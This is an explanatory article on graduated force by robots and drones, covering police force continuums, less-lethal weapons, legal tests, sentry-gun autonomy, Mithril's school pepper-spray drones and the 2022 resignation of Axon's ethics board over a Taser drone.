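# Graduated Response and Escalation Risk in Robots Authorized to Use Force

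## What graded force is, and which machines can use it

Graduated response is a rule for matching force to a threat, raising or lowering it in steps as the threat or the resistance changes. Police officers have long worked under such rules. Some makers of security robots now apply them to machines, which can play a spoken warning, then sound a siren, and then spray, shock or strike a person. A few military sentry guns go from a warning to live rounds.

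*Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, uses "robot" to mean any machine that senses its surroundings, processes what it senses and acts on the world. This broad meaning covers both a drone that a pilot flies by video link and a gun turret that finds people by itself.

Use of force means physical coercion of a person, from a hand on the arm to a gunshot. Some police departments also count drawing a weapon or handcuffing, so two departments can report different totals for the same conduct. Escalation means that one or both sides use more force as they react to each other. De-escalation means reducing tension or force through time, distance, talk or withdrawal.

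### The police ladder

Many police departments write their graduated response down as a force continuum, a policy that ranks kinds of force and matches each to a level of resistance. A typical one has six steps:

1. Presence: a uniformed officer is there, and uses no force.
2. Spoken command: a calm request, then something shorter and louder, such as "Stop."
3. Hands: grabs, holds and joint locks, and after those punches and kicks.
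4. Pepper spray or a Taser.
5. Baton.
6. Firearm, for a serious threat to the officer or to someone else.

The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, gives a nearly identical example in *The Use-of-Force Continuum* (2009), except that spray, Taser and baton share one level. Police departments design their continuums differently, and *Examining Less Lethal Force Policy and the Force Continuum* (2013) compared the designs across the United States.

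The National Institute of Justice allows officers to move between levels of force within seconds, so an officer who meets a gunman may start at the highest level. Under a graduated response, the same officer should reduce force once the gunman drops the weapon, so a machine that can only increase force does not meet the definition.

The ladder fits most machines badly in one place because they have no hands. Some police robots are partial exceptions, with arms that can open doors, and Isaacs and colleagues recount that Los Angeles County deputies used a robot in 2016 to disarm a barricaded hostage-taker. But a small drone or a gun turret cannot take someone by the wrist, which is the mildest physical force a police officer has, so it goes from sound straight to chemicals, electricity or impact. Findings about officers, who could always use their hands, should carry somewhat less weight when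 applied to such a machine.

### Less-lethal weapons

A less-lethal weapon is designed to stop a person with a lower risk of death than a firearm. Because it can still kill, the *United Nations Human Rights Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* (2019) avoids the word "non-lethal".

Some of these weapons are chemical irritants, such as pepper spray and tear gas, which inflame the eyes and airways. Electric weapons such as the Taser send a high-voltage, low-amperage current into the body from a distance. Impact weapons hit the person and range from batons and rubber bullets to drones that ram someone at speed. Dazzling lights and very loud sounds disorient people.

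Sound is hard to classify because a siren can be a warning or a weapon, depending on how loud it is. Axon, which makes the Taser, bought a drone firm whose product fires a salvo of five 165-decibel blasts, according to Isaacs and colleagues. A handgun shot measures about 140 decibels, and the scale is logarithmic, so the difference is large. A maker could list that device as a "distraction" near the bottom of a ladder of force, though a person standing next to it might reasonably consider it a weapon.

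The same step on a force ladder can also harm some people more than others. UN Human Rights asks for special care with children, pregnant women, elderly people, people with disabilities or mental health problems, and people under the influence of drugs or alcohol. It cites British medical advice that people with heart disease may be more likely to suffer cardiac effects from a Taser. A ladder ranks weapons by their usual effect, so whoever uses it still has to consider the person the force would be used on.

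Using a less-lethal weapon is substitution if the user would otherwise have used a more harmful weapon, and added use if they would otherwise have used less force or none. Police can use the same pepper spray in both ways in one week, and a count of how often they used it does not show which uses were which.

### Necessity and proportionality

A continuum is only a policy, and it must comply with the law. International human rights standards set two main tests, necessity and proportionality. UN Human Rights defines force as necessary when no reasonable alternative appears available at that moment to achieve a legitimate law enforcement aim, and officials use only the minimum force that the aim requires. Force is proportionate when it, and the harm one can expect from it, match the threat or the offence. Force can pass one test and fail the other. For example, shooting a fleeing shoplifter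 may be the only way to stop them, but it is still grossly disproportionate.

In the office's example, officials may not use force likely to cause moderate or severe injury just to make someone obey an order when that person is only resisting passively, such as by sitting down and refusing to move. The simplest escalation rule to program is a timer that moves to the next step if the person hasn't complied after a set number of seconds. Such a rule would treat a person who sits still, or who is deaf or confused, like an attacker, and it would fail the proportionality test as soon as it reached a step likely to injure.

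US constitutional law sets a looser standard, which does not require officers to use the least force that would have worked. Under *Graham v. Connor* (1989), courts judge force by its "objective reasonableness", meaning whether a reasonable officer on the scene could have used it, given the seriousness of the crime, the immediate threat and any resistance or flight.

### Who decides: three levels of autonomy

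With a remote-controlled machine, a person decides on and triggers each use of force. With a supervised machine, the software selects or proposes an action, and a person must approve it or can stop it. An autonomous machine applies force without a person deciding on that use.

Military writers use a parallel set of terms: human "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". The match is imperfect because "in the loop" covers every system that waits for a human command, whether the person did all the work or only confirmed the software's choice. "Supervised" is also ambiguous, since it can describe a machine that needs approval to fire or one that fires unless vetoed. The difference can be fatal, because only the second kind will fire if the operator looks away.

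Most armed police robots today are remote-controlled. In the best-known case, police in Dallas killed a sniper during a 2016 standoff by using a robot to detonate explosives. *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'* (Har and Lauer, 2022) reports that this was the first time US police had killed a suspect with a robot. The force was not graded, since the robot carried a single lethal charge. The clearest example of graded force from a remote-controlled machine is a school-security drone. According to The Washington Times (2025), its pilots order a gunman to disarm, then escalate through sirens, pepper spray and flash-bangs to ramming.

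There are few other examples. Isaacs and colleagues describe force by police robots as rare. They mention that police outside the United States have used robots armed with pepper spray, tear gas and paintballs, and that the robot maker Ghost Robotics has demonstrated one with a firearm. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026), Axon halted work on a drone with a Taser in 2022 after members of its ethics board resigned. A human was meant to control that drone too.

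Examples of the other two levels come from outside policing, in sentry guns, which are turrets that detect and track people around a border or a base. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) found only three models. One was Israel's Sentry Tech, which the army used along the Gaza border. It reportedly could only alert an operator, who then took over. The other two, Samsung's SGR-A1 and DODAAM's Super aEgis II, were South Korean.

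The Super aEgis II is the best documented example of supervised force. DODAAM designed it to carry out every step from detection to firing without a person, with a speech interface to question and warn anyone it found. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. The company then added three modes, which SIPRI describes. In the first, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to shoot. In the second, the gun can proceed on its own while an operator watches and can override it. In the third, it operates autonomously, without real-time supervision.

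DODAAM has said that all its customers chose the password mode. If so, autonomous force was available but no customer had switched it on. But the claim comes from the manufacturer and dates from before 2017, and outsiders can't easily check which mode a gun at an air base is in. The system also has only two levels of response, a spoken warning and then fire from a 12.7 mm machine gun.

### The disputed case of the SGR-A1

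The record does not clearly show that autonomous guns already guard the Korean border, although people often cite the SGR-A1 as proof of this in arguments about killer robots.

Accounts of the Samsung gun's warnings conflict. The Register (2007) found no indication from Samsung that the gun could warn people before firing, and noted that it appeared to have no speakers or microphones. Velez-Green (2015), in *The South Korean Sentry*, wrote that it could issue spoken warnings and recognize a surrender, such as a person dropping a weapon and raising both hands. According to SIPRI, a human operator gives the warning through the gun's audio equipment, then decides whether to shoot based on how the person reacts. The later accounts agree that a warning was possible but leave open whether a person or a recording spoke it.

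South Korea's armed robot had a less-lethal option, but it may not have been a step between a warning and lethal force. The New York Sun's *Armed Robots May Patrol Korean Border* reported that the country's Commerce Ministry had unveiled a robot that could sound an alarm and fire rubber bullets or a machine gun. Samsung's sales literature, quoted in IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin’s latest*, describes a lethal or a non-lethal weapon "installed for various missions", which suggests that the owner chooses the weapon beforehand. The same article lists an acoustic device strong enough to cause nausea. SlashGear's *Everything We Know About Samsung's Machine Gun Robots* instead describes a sequence of alarm, rubber bullets and live rounds, but this account is secondhand, and no source closer to the manufacturer confirms that a single gun could use all three in one encounter.

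Whether the robot has an autonomous mode is the most disputed point. Velez-Green thought it likely, citing a report for the US Office of Naval Research, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and press coverage. He also cited a 2007 remark by the head of Samsung's development team that a human should make the final decision to shoot, and inferred from "should" that the robot was able to make it. This is weak evidence, because an engineer could say the same of a gun without that ability. Samsung denied the mode in 2007 and again in 2010, when a spokesman said the robots could not fire automatically at what they detected. Velez-Green replied that neither the company nor the government could risk admitting it, which is fair, but it also means that no denial could count as evidence against the mode. Human Rights Watch (2012), which campaigns against autonomous weapons and had reason to stress the danger,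 described a gun that fires if a human grants the command.

Sources also disagree about whether the SGR-A1 was deployed on the border. Velez-Green reported that several units were operating in the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas. According to SIPRI, the 1953 armistice bars weapons of this kind from the zone, and the army never fielded one there but tested the gun in Afghanistan and Iraq and had retired it by 2017. On balance, the SGR-A1 looks like a remote-controlled gun with automatic detection, so it is a poor example of autonomous force and an even poorer one of graded autonomous force.

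### What machines already do without a person

Even when a human controls the trigger, the machine may carry out earlier steps on its own. Navigation is already largely automated. Some security robots patrol without supervision, and police drones can fly preset routes. TechSpot, citing figures from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reported that by February 2026 more than 1,000 US public safety agencies held the federal waivers they need to automate drone operations.

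Detection is also common. Patrol robots flag an open window or a person in a restricted area, and some have facial recognition. The sentry guns have the most advanced tracking and aiming. The Super aEgis II can supposedly lock on to a human-sized target at 3 kilometres by day and 2.2 by night. But these guns recognize targets crudely, mainly by heat and motion, and SIPRI concludes that they cannot tell a civilian from a soldier.

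So the decision to use force is the main task that people have kept for themselves, and on at least one product they kept it because customers asked for that. A company that wanted to sell an autonomous pepper-spray robot would not have to invent much, but that doesn't tell us whether its software would make good decisions. People who agree on all the facts above still disagree about what to do.

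Some argue that graded machines save lives, because a machine has no life to protect and so can warn, wait and use spray where a frightened officer would shoot. Others, with EFF among the most persistent, argue that such machines encourage the use of force by making it easy and normal, and that police robots should therefore carry no weapons, not even less-lethal ones. *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots* (Guariglia, 2026) is the latest statement of this view. A third group would accept graded machines only if a human operator decides on every use of force and narrow rules limit when the operator may use it.

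## The case that graded machines reduce harm

The argument that graded machines save lives starts with the fear that can lead officers to shoot. An officer who sees a dark object in someone's hand may have a second to decide what it is, and could die by guessing wrong, so the officer has a reason to shoot before finding out. That reason doesn't apply to a machine, because if the object is a gun and the person fires it, the shot would damage equipment rather than kill an officer.

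Supporters say that a machine can wait where an officer can't, and can be shot without returning fire. It can also begin with the mildest step, such as a spoken warning, and go on to a siren if that fails, whereas an officer who tries a warning on an armed person may be killed before trying anything else. A machine stored in the building beforehand can also reach the scene before the police.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long made a similar argument about war. He argues that a robot needs no drive to preserve itself, so it doesn't have to shoot first when it is unsure who is in front of it, and that neither fear nor anger distorts its decisions. Arkin had in mind lethal robots that decide for themselves when to fire. Such robots would need software that can tell a fighter from a civilian, and SIPRI found no such ability in the sentry guns it studied. But much of the argument also applies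 to remote-controlled machines, because a pilot a thousand miles away is in no physical danger and doesn't have to shoot first either.

Fear can also make police do too little. In 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and officers took 77 minutes to reach and kill him. The Dallas Observer's *Texas Schools Add Attack Drones To Protect Students* reports that state senator Royce West, speaking at a drone demonstration, said the officers had hesitated to enter the room and pointed to the danger they faced. Police can send in a drone without risking an officer's life.

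The argument has a limit, though, because taking the officer out of danger doesn't protect anyone else at the scene. A machine can wait for hours if a man with a knife is alone in a parking lot, but not if he is holding the knife to somebody's throat.

### Rick Smith on replacing the gun

Rick Smith, the founder of Axon, makes a broader case. In *The End of Killing* (2019), Smith calls killing a technology problem and argues that police rely on guns because nothing else works as well at stopping a dangerous person, so the way to end police killings is to build something that does. A National Policing Institute review quotes Smith's conclusion: "When non-lethal force performs better than lethal force, killing becomes unjustifiable." Smith thinks that by 2030 no police officer should have to kill.

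An officer whose less-lethal weapon works less often than a handgun still has a reason to carry the handgun, and Smith accepts that the replacement must be more accurate and effective. One of the book's stories shows the gap he wants to fill. Marines at a checkpoint in Iraq had nothing to use between a hand signal and a rifle. They signalled to a speeding ambulance to stop, and when it kept coming they shot at its tires and engine, killing a pregnant woman inside.

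Smith's best evidence comes from Cincinnati. After a series of police shootings and a riot, civil rights attorney Scott Greenwood joined a civilian board that helped set police policy. He was sceptical of Tasers but approved a trial and then a wide rollout. He told Smith that the city's police went 27 months without firing a shot. However, Greenwood was also pressing the department to use less force, so it's hard to know how much the Taser contributed. The officers also dealt with people face to face, so Cincinnati is weak evidence about a drone flown from another state.

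Much of the book is about how people judge new weapons. Smith complains that critics ask what is wrong with a Taser when they should ask whether it is better than a gun. That is fair where a gun is the real alternative. In San Francisco, which had not issued Tasers as of 2018, Smith counts more than a hundred police shootings since 2000 and suspects that a less-lethal weapon could have kept most of them from becoming deadly. This is a guess, and Smith sells Tasers. He also dismisses the worry that non-lethal weapons make armed conflict more likely, saying that no study supports it.

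Days after Uvalde, Smith (2022), in *How non-lethal armed drones can help address school shootings*, applied the idea to schools. He compared armed drones to fire sprinklers, which hold a fire down until the firefighters come. He proposed three rules:

1. The drones must never be able to kill.
2. A highly trained law enforcement official must control each decision to use force and take moral and legal responsibility for it.
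3. An oversight committee must review a recording of every use.

Axon soon paused its own Taser drone, but another company has since put a similar idea into schools.

### How the school drones work

Mithril Defense, of Austin, Texas, sells a system called Campus Guardian Angel, and many reports use that name for the company too. Justin Marston, who used to work in cybersecurity, and Bill King, a retired Navy SEAL, founded the company. Marston got the idea from the small drones that soldiers use against each other in Ukraine.

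A teacher raises the alarm with a panic button or phone app. In Volusia County, Florida, the schools' gun-detection software can also send the company a location and a picture of the suspect, according to ClickOrlando's *Deltona High School will deploy new drones for emergencies on campus* (2026). The alarm goes to a control room in Austin. Government Technology's *Texas Startup Proposes New Defense Against School Shooters* describes a team of 11 there, including four pilots, a commander, one person who tracks the attacker, another who picks camera views to share with police, and people who talk to teachers, students and parents. The pilots, many of them competitive drone racers, launch drones from boxes in the school and steer them by live video, using a 3D map of the building.

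The company aims to respond within 5 seconds, reach the attacker within 15 and "degrade or incapacitate" them within 50 or 60. Marston explained these targets to Central Florida Public Media (*Drones vs. active shooter*, 2026) by saying that most mass shootings are over in two minutes, while help takes three to eight. The company counts from the alarm, so its 15 seconds exclude the time between the first shot and someone pressing a button.

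This drone's steps run from a spoken order up to ramming, and its pilots can skip some of them. Khristof Oborski, the company's director of tactical operations, says in Dawn's *Drones to fight school shooters* (2026) that if a student is walking down a corridor with a gun, the operators use the drone's radio to try to talk the student into putting it down. If the attacker is already shooting people, he says, they go straight to ramming or pepper gel. Marston told Magill (2025), in *Pepper Spray Drones in Schools*, that the pilots keep applying force until the attacker surrenders or hides where the drones can't reach, and that if the attacker hides, the drones guard the area. On paper, this is a graduated response, because the threat determines where the pilots start and the force ends when the attacker surrenders.

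A drone can be more patient than an officer with a student who is only carrying a gun. Once the shooting starts, waiting would lead to more deaths, and the drone's advantages are that it is close by and expendable. "If we get shot, we don't care, we're just a lump of plastic," Marston says in The Droning Company's *Drones May Stop School Shootings*. King told WPTV, in *Florida begins deploying drones at schools to stop mass shootings*, that he would love an attacker to shoot at the drone, because those bullets aren't going toward students. The company says it will send more drones if an attacker brings one down.

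Ramming is the harshest step. Notebookcheck compares the force to that of a beanbag round, a small bag of shot that police fire from a shotgun. But Dawn puts the drone's weight at about two pounds, while The Washington Times puts it at four to six. At the same speed, a six-pound drone hits with three times the energy of a two-pound one, so the comparison is unlikely to hold for both weights.

A human makes every decision to use force. The Washington Times reports that only a sworn school district officer may authorize it. This brings the system close to Smith's second rule, although the person flying the drone need not be a police officer. The requirement for an officer's authorization seems fairly new, since Marston told Magill in April 2025 that the company was still working out who would take responsibility.

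The company does not limit the drones to shootings; the test is whether a situation could turn lethal. Marston told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the drones wouldn't break up a schoolyard fight but could respond if a student pulled a knife. Jonathan Thompson, who heads the National Sheriffs' Association, told The Washington Times that there is a fine line between someone trying to do harm and someone likely to, and that it takes professionals to tell the difference.

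Supporters also expect the drones to deter attacks. King argues that school shooters often have a specific picture of how the day will go, and might give up the plan if they knew drones would spoil it. Marston adds that shooters would face pain, humiliation and jail instead of a "blaze of glory". Deterrence is plausible for some attackers, but nobody has tested it.

The drones' lower price also strengthens the case. Marguerite Roza, who studies education finance at Georgetown University, estimated for The Washington Times that the drones cost about $20 per student a year, compared with $220 for a full-time security officer. The Texas Tribune's *Photos* later gave a price of about $8 per student a month, or $96 a year, which is nearly five times Roza's figure for the drones but less than half her figure for an officer.

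### The 2026 pilots and the tests so far

Florida was the first state to pay for the drones, with $557,000 for three high schools: Deltona in Volusia County, Boyd H. Anderson in Broward County and Godby in Leon County. Deltona has about 40 drones in 13 boxes, which do not cover the whole 72-acre campus. A company employee said the aim was to protect a few strategic places, such as the cafeteria, gym and auditorium (WTXL, *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus*). Florida has since approved another $564,000.

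Georgia's legislature approved roughly $500,000 for five schools, but the state had not finished choosing them by late July. In Colorado, a charter school called John Adams Academy is paying for its own drones. The company said in August that its drones were protecting schools in three states, according to WBAP's *Austin Company Deploys School Safety Drones In Three States* (2026). The program is less advanced in Texas than some headlines suggest. The Texas Tribune corrected its story to say that the Spring Branch district had not committed to the program, and the Boerne district was testing the drones without a contract.

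The drones' toughest opponents so far have been three special forces shooters, who played the attackers in the company's first school demonstration. Marston told Government Technology that waves of drones overwhelmed them. By March 2026 the company had held 25 demonstrations. In one, at a high school in Boerne in January, police officers, state troopers and federal officials searched for a pretend shooter while the drones carried medical supplies to actors playing the injured. The company has also used dummies. A drone knocked a punching dummy to the ground, and at Deltona in May three drones circled a plastic dummy until an officer tackled it.

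These tests show that good pilots can fly through a school quickly and get in someone's way. A dummy can't duck or fire back, and a role-player knows that the drone is part of an exercise. Most accounts of the tests also come from the company or from reporters it invited to watch.

No news report up to early December 2026 describes any use of the drones against a real attacker. In October, *Could drones stop a school shooter* (Roebuck, 2026) still described the 15 seconds as an aim.

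### Objections from school-safety specialists

Several specialists worry that the pilots will hit the wrong person. Curtis Lavarello, head of the School Safety Advocacy Council, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a drone might go after a fleeing student, or that a pilot might mistake a police officer for the shooter, especially after a false alarm. Kenneth Trump, a school-safety consultant, asks in National School Safety and Security Services' *Weaponized School Drones* how someone watching a screen would tell an attacker from a staff member trying to stop the attack. He adds that pepper spray seldom stays on one person and could reach students with breathing problems.

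Marston told Magill that the company's operators would use the school's cameras to help decide whether a threat was real before they launched a drone. They also talk to police and to the teachers who raised the alarm. These checks should catch some mistakes, but they take time, and the company has promised to respond in five seconds. A sworn officer then has to authorize any force. Georgia plans to include schools with no officer on campus, where approval would have to come from elsewhere. The company hasn't publicly shown that it can do all this in 15 seconds during a messy alarm.

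Finding the attacker may also be difficult. In *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026), Michael Dorn, a consultant who testifies as an expert in school-shooting trials, says that several teachers often press their buttons at once and that gunmen have moved very fast. The attacker may therefore be in another part of the building before anyone has worked out the location, he says. Marston replied that his team can speak directly with the teachers who press the buttons.

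Doors are a more basic problem, because the drones can't open them and teachers shut and lock as many as they can in a lockdown. The company says its drones carry lances that can break windows without ballistic film, and that police can open a door and send a drone in ahead of them. Guarding the door is a good result if the attacker is locked in a room alone, but not if there are children inside with him. At Uvalde, the shooting that inspired the company, the gunman was inside with children, so drones would probably have had to stop him before he reached a classroom.

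Even a drone that reaches the right person may not stop them. Laura Carno, who trains teachers to use guns in a crisis, told The Washington Times that any distraction is better than nothing, but that a killer can keep shooting through it. King replies that the drones don't have to knock anyone out to be useful, because an attacker who is running from them or swatting at them is not shooting people.

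The drones also lack field evidence. Trump wants independent research before schools buy them, and Dorn would first ask whether a school had done everything more likely to prevent deaths, such as practising lockdowns and training staff. Marston compares the drones to sprinklers, telling Blad that schools should hold fire drills and keep extinguishers, but that he wouldn't send his children to one without sprinklers. Sprinklers have put out real fires, however, and the comparison assumes that the drones would work too, which the critics doubt.

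The pilots are unlikely to show whether the drones work. Florida plans to count violent incidents, measure response times and ask parents, students and staff whether they feel safer. Blad cites a count of 13 school shootings with injuries or deaths in the United States by late May 2026. The country has about 100,000 public schools, so at that rate one such shooting would be expected across nine typical schools in well over a century. Even if everyone surveyed at Deltona felt safer, that would not show whether the drones work.

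### What has to be true

The case for graded machines rests on several factual assumptions, and the school drones support some of them better than others.

- **Officers' fear for themselves causes many avoidable shootings.** If officers shoot mostly to protect other people, or because they misread what they see, a pilot looking at a video feed could make the same mistakes in complete safety.
- **The operator can identify the right person quickly.** Patience helps with this, but in a school shooting there is no time for it.
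- **Mild steps work on the people who matter.** So far the evidence is from role-players and dummies. Someone who is suicidal, drugged or set on killing may ignore a siren.
- **The machine does not make the person more violent.** King expects attackers to turn on the drone. EFF calls antagonizing an active shooter with a small drone dangerous, and no real case exists to decide between them.
- **Owners use the machine in place of guns, and not in place of talking.** During a mass shooting this is nearly certain, because the police would otherwise shoot the attacker. It is much less certain in everyday policing, where most encounters involve no gun at all. A student with a knife falls somewhere in between, since a teacher or an officer might have talked that student down.

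## The case that graded machines encourage force

Opponents of armed police robots mostly accept that pepper spray is better than a bullet. What they doubt is that police would save the spray for people they would otherwise have shot. EFF has campaigned against armed police robots since 2021. The ban that EFF wants covers machines on the ground and in the air, remote-controlled or automated, lethal or less lethal. Four arguments support a ban that wide, and they need separate tests:

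1. A mild option lowers the threshold for acting, so police use force on people they would otherwise have talked to or left alone.
2. Machines make force cheap and easy to scale up, so there will be more of it.
3. Permission for rare emergencies spreads to routine work.
4. A machine cannot weigh necessity or respect human dignity, so even mild force by a machine is wrong.

The first three are predictions about what police will do, and evidence could show they are false. The last is a moral claim, and its main point would hold even if the machines never made a mistake.

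### A lower threshold

Suppose a man has locked himself in his parked car and won't come out, and nobody is in danger. An officer with only a gun can't justify using it, so the officer talks or waits. An operator with a pepper-spray drone could spray the man instead, which is quick and probably does no lasting harm. That would be a use of force that wouldn't have happened without the drone.

The label "less lethal" may itself encourage force. Common Dreams (2014) quotes Christof Heyns, a law professor at the University of Pretoria and then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, warning that officers may rely on the label and fail to check whether they are using more force than they need. The ACLU, a US civil liberties group, raised a similar objection to a North Dakota bill that banned lethal weapons on police drones but did not cover other weapons, saying "Drones make it too easy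 to use force."

Distance may lower the threshold for using force further. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed et al., 2023) cites scholars of military drones who warn that operators see people as figures on a screen and often decide as a team, which can weaken each operator's sense of responsibility. Soldiers work under different rules, so this applies only loosely to police pilots. The report also mentions police who used ordinary Tasers on young children, people in handcuffs and people who had resisted only verbally. So some officers use a milder weapon where a gun would be unthinkable, though these cases can't show how often.

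But distance also removes the operator's fear, as supporters of these machines stress. A post on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, adds that a robot that can deliver a lethal attack can usually deliver tear gas or a flash-bang instead.

Denying police the milder tool may also leave them with only the gun. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar argument when he vetoed a bill to restrict weapons on robots, writing that police sometimes use remotely operated robots with less-lethal force to drive armed, barricaded suspects into the open. Police Magazine noted that his wording almost repeated the police lobby's, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Without the robot, officers might wait longer or go in with guns.

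The threshold argument fairly easily supports the conclusion that graded machines lead to more force, but showing that they lead to more harm takes another step. If drones prevented one fatal shooting and added 300 uses of pepper spray, force would be used more often, but fewer people would die. Whether that is a good trade depends on how badly the spray hurts people and who they are. Studies of Tasers carried by officers come closest to measuring this trade, but a review funded by Axon found only three that could establish cause and effect, and their results were mixed.

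The argument that machines could replace police shootings is also far weaker in countries where police rarely shoot anyone, because there are few shootings to replace. Friedman and colleagues put fatal police shootings in the United States at over a thousand in a year, compared with eleven police killings in Germany and three in England and Wales.

### Cheap force

An officer who uses force has to travel to the scene, stand near the person and risk getting hurt. These demands on officers limit how much force a department can use, and drones reduce all of them. The robot that killed the Dallas sniper was a bomb-disposal machine, a type that can cost six figures and often trails a control cable. Popular Science's *Armed police robots will be a threat to public safety* argues that arming such robots sets a precedent for arming inexpensive quadcopters.

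Police already have many of the drones. In November 2026 Axon announced that it would invest $1.2 billion in Skydio, a leading supplier of police drones, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026). Axon will become the only distributor of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada. The deal's stated aim is to expand programs that send a drone to an emergency call as a first responder. Axon says these programs have cut response times to priority calls by as much as 65%, according to Roebuck's *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police* (2026). Sending drones to calls is a long way from arming them, but the company that makes the Taser will now sell these drones and has already designed a Taser module to attach to a drone.

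EFF is worried about Skydio because its chief executive, Adam Bry, said in a podcast interview that it was "misguided" for a technology company to ban customers from particular uses. EFF concludes that Skydio won't restrict what its customers do, but this stretches Bry's remark, since the interviewer had asked only about the military. EFF argues more convincingly that whether American police arm their drones depends more on companies' promises than on laws, although a few states, including Oregon, Virginia and Wisconsin, ban weaponized drones outright.

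Low cost leads to more force only if someone wants to use more of it than they can now. A cheap drone also makes it easier to watch and wait. And a remote-controlled machine still needs a person for every use, so a department with four pilots can't spray forty people at once. Autonomous machines would remove that limit, so the argument about scale is strong against them but much weaker against the remote-controlled drones that companies sell today.

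### From emergencies to routine work

Critics call the spread of emergency powers "mission creep". In Stanford CIS's *A New York Lawmaker Wants to Ban Police Use of Armed Robots*, Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology at the New School, gives the example of SWAT teams, the heavily armed units that American police created to handle bank robberies and armed riots. The teams now mostly serve drug warrants, as many as 60,000 times a year. Asaro worries that a robot's success in one rare hostage case could justify using robots much more widely.

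EFF points to military-grade Predator drones that flew over protests. Popular Science traces the rubber bullet from British forces in Northern Ireland to police departments, where it is now common. Popular Science also describes a harm that would arise even if police never used an armed robot. In 2015 the California Highway Patrol sent a bomb-disposal robot with a pizza to a man holding a knife on a highway overpass, and persuaded him to come down. People may be less willing to deal with such a robot if it could be carrying a bomb.

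This kind of argument needs a mechanism, since one permission doesn't logically entail the next. One plausible mechanism is that a department that has bought a machine and trained a crew will look for chances to use it, and each use will make the next seem more ordinary. Another is that the rule leaves the officer in charge to decide what counts as an "emergency."

The evidence for the argument is lopsided, though, because critics pick their examples from the tools that spread, and nobody compiles a list of equipment that went unused. Armed robots like the one used in Dallas have not become routine in the ten years since. Permission can also be withdrawn. In November 2022 San Francisco's supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police kill with robots in what one of them called "a virtually unimaginable emergency", but the city banned the practice before the end of the year.

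Police robots' use of pepper spray seems more likely to spread than their use of bombs. Police have no everyday need for a bomb, but on every shift they meet people who refuse to move, leave or calm down. The company behind the school drones has already said it could respond to a student with a knife, a much lesser threat than the mass shootings that inspired the product. EFF expects those drones to help normalize armed drones for other policing problems.

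### The Axon Taser drone

Axon's attempt to put a Taser on a drone left a detailed record of people weighing these arguments about a real product. The company had set up an AI Ethics Board of outside academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers. The board could only advise, but Axon sometimes followed its advice, for example by keeping facial recognition off its body cameras.

In 2021 Axon told the board about ION, a Taser module for drones and robots. The board spent more than a year on it and chose to judge only the use it found most persuasive, in which police face an armed person who would be dangerous to approach. A Taser reaches at most 25 feet, and officers usually have to be closer to hit reliably, so they often turn to their guns. A drone could carry the Taser to the person instead.

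The board then designed the best trial it could. A human had to decide on each use, so an operator could not, for instance, tell the drone to fire at everyone holding a gun. The Taser would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that policy allowed firing it. Operators had to be at the scene, lawmakers had to authorize the program, and the public would later see the video.

In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against even this trial, on the assumption that Axon would adopt every safeguard. The four in favor thought that the safeguards reduced the risks enough to justify a trial in a few cities, given how many people police shoot. The majority's reasons, as Friedman and colleagues describe them, had more to do with American policing than with the drone:

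- Policies work only if someone enforces them, and departments often don't.
- Legal immunity protects many officers from lawsuits, and their employers almost always pay when they lose.
- The country has some 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, while the board had designed its trial for an ideal one.
- Axon could vet a department but not everyone it later hired. In an average year, Florida agencies employed just under 1,100 officers whom other agencies had fired.
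- Spending on weapons could crowd out alternatives, such as sending someone other than police to a person in a mental health crisis.

These are good reasons to expect misuse. But most of them would count against any new police weapon, even one safer than everything officers now carry, and the same officers will keep carrying guns while everyone waits for reform.

Less than three weeks after the vote, and nine days after the Uvalde shooting, Axon announced a Taser drone for schools. The drones would be kept in the ceilings, and a remote operator would use the school's cameras to guide one to the attacker. If the Taser failed, the drone could ram the person, according to Fortune (2022). Smith said the only workable response to a mass shooter was then "another person with a gun".

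The board had never evaluated this use. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that the board's chair, law professor Barry Friedman, said he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting its members. Members objected that mass shooters often wear body armor, which can defeat a Taser, and that a drone can't open a door, though Axon later suggested cutting openings in the doors. The plan also relied on constant camera surveillance, which the board had opposed for years.

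Nine of the twelve members resigned on June 6. They wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that the drone had "no realistic chance" of solving mass shootings and that they had lost faith in Axon as a responsible partner. Days earlier, Smith had told the Associated Press that he was pressing ahead because the drone could save lives and the public should discuss it, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Now he announced that Axon was "pausing work on this project", which Techdirt's *Company That Turned ‘Excited Delirium’ Into A Thing Thinks It Can Prevent* (2022) pointed out is not the same as scrapping it.

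The nine published their full reasons in January 2023, with the Policing Project at New York University. They were willing to believe that Axon meant well, but thought the technology would be too easy to abuse until police accountability improved. The critics in this debate are a small, connected group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately. One of the nine, Jennifer Lynch, worked for EFF, and Friedman and two Policing Project colleagues also wrote *Regulating Police Robots*.

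Axon remained interested in armed robots. In April 2023 its website mentioned opportunities for "less-lethal robotic payloads", and that July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian firm that had fitted drones with very loud "distraction" devices. A new advisory council, led by an Axon executive, had replaced the ethics board. A spokesperson told The Markup that the company was still exploring the Taser drone but had nothing to sell.

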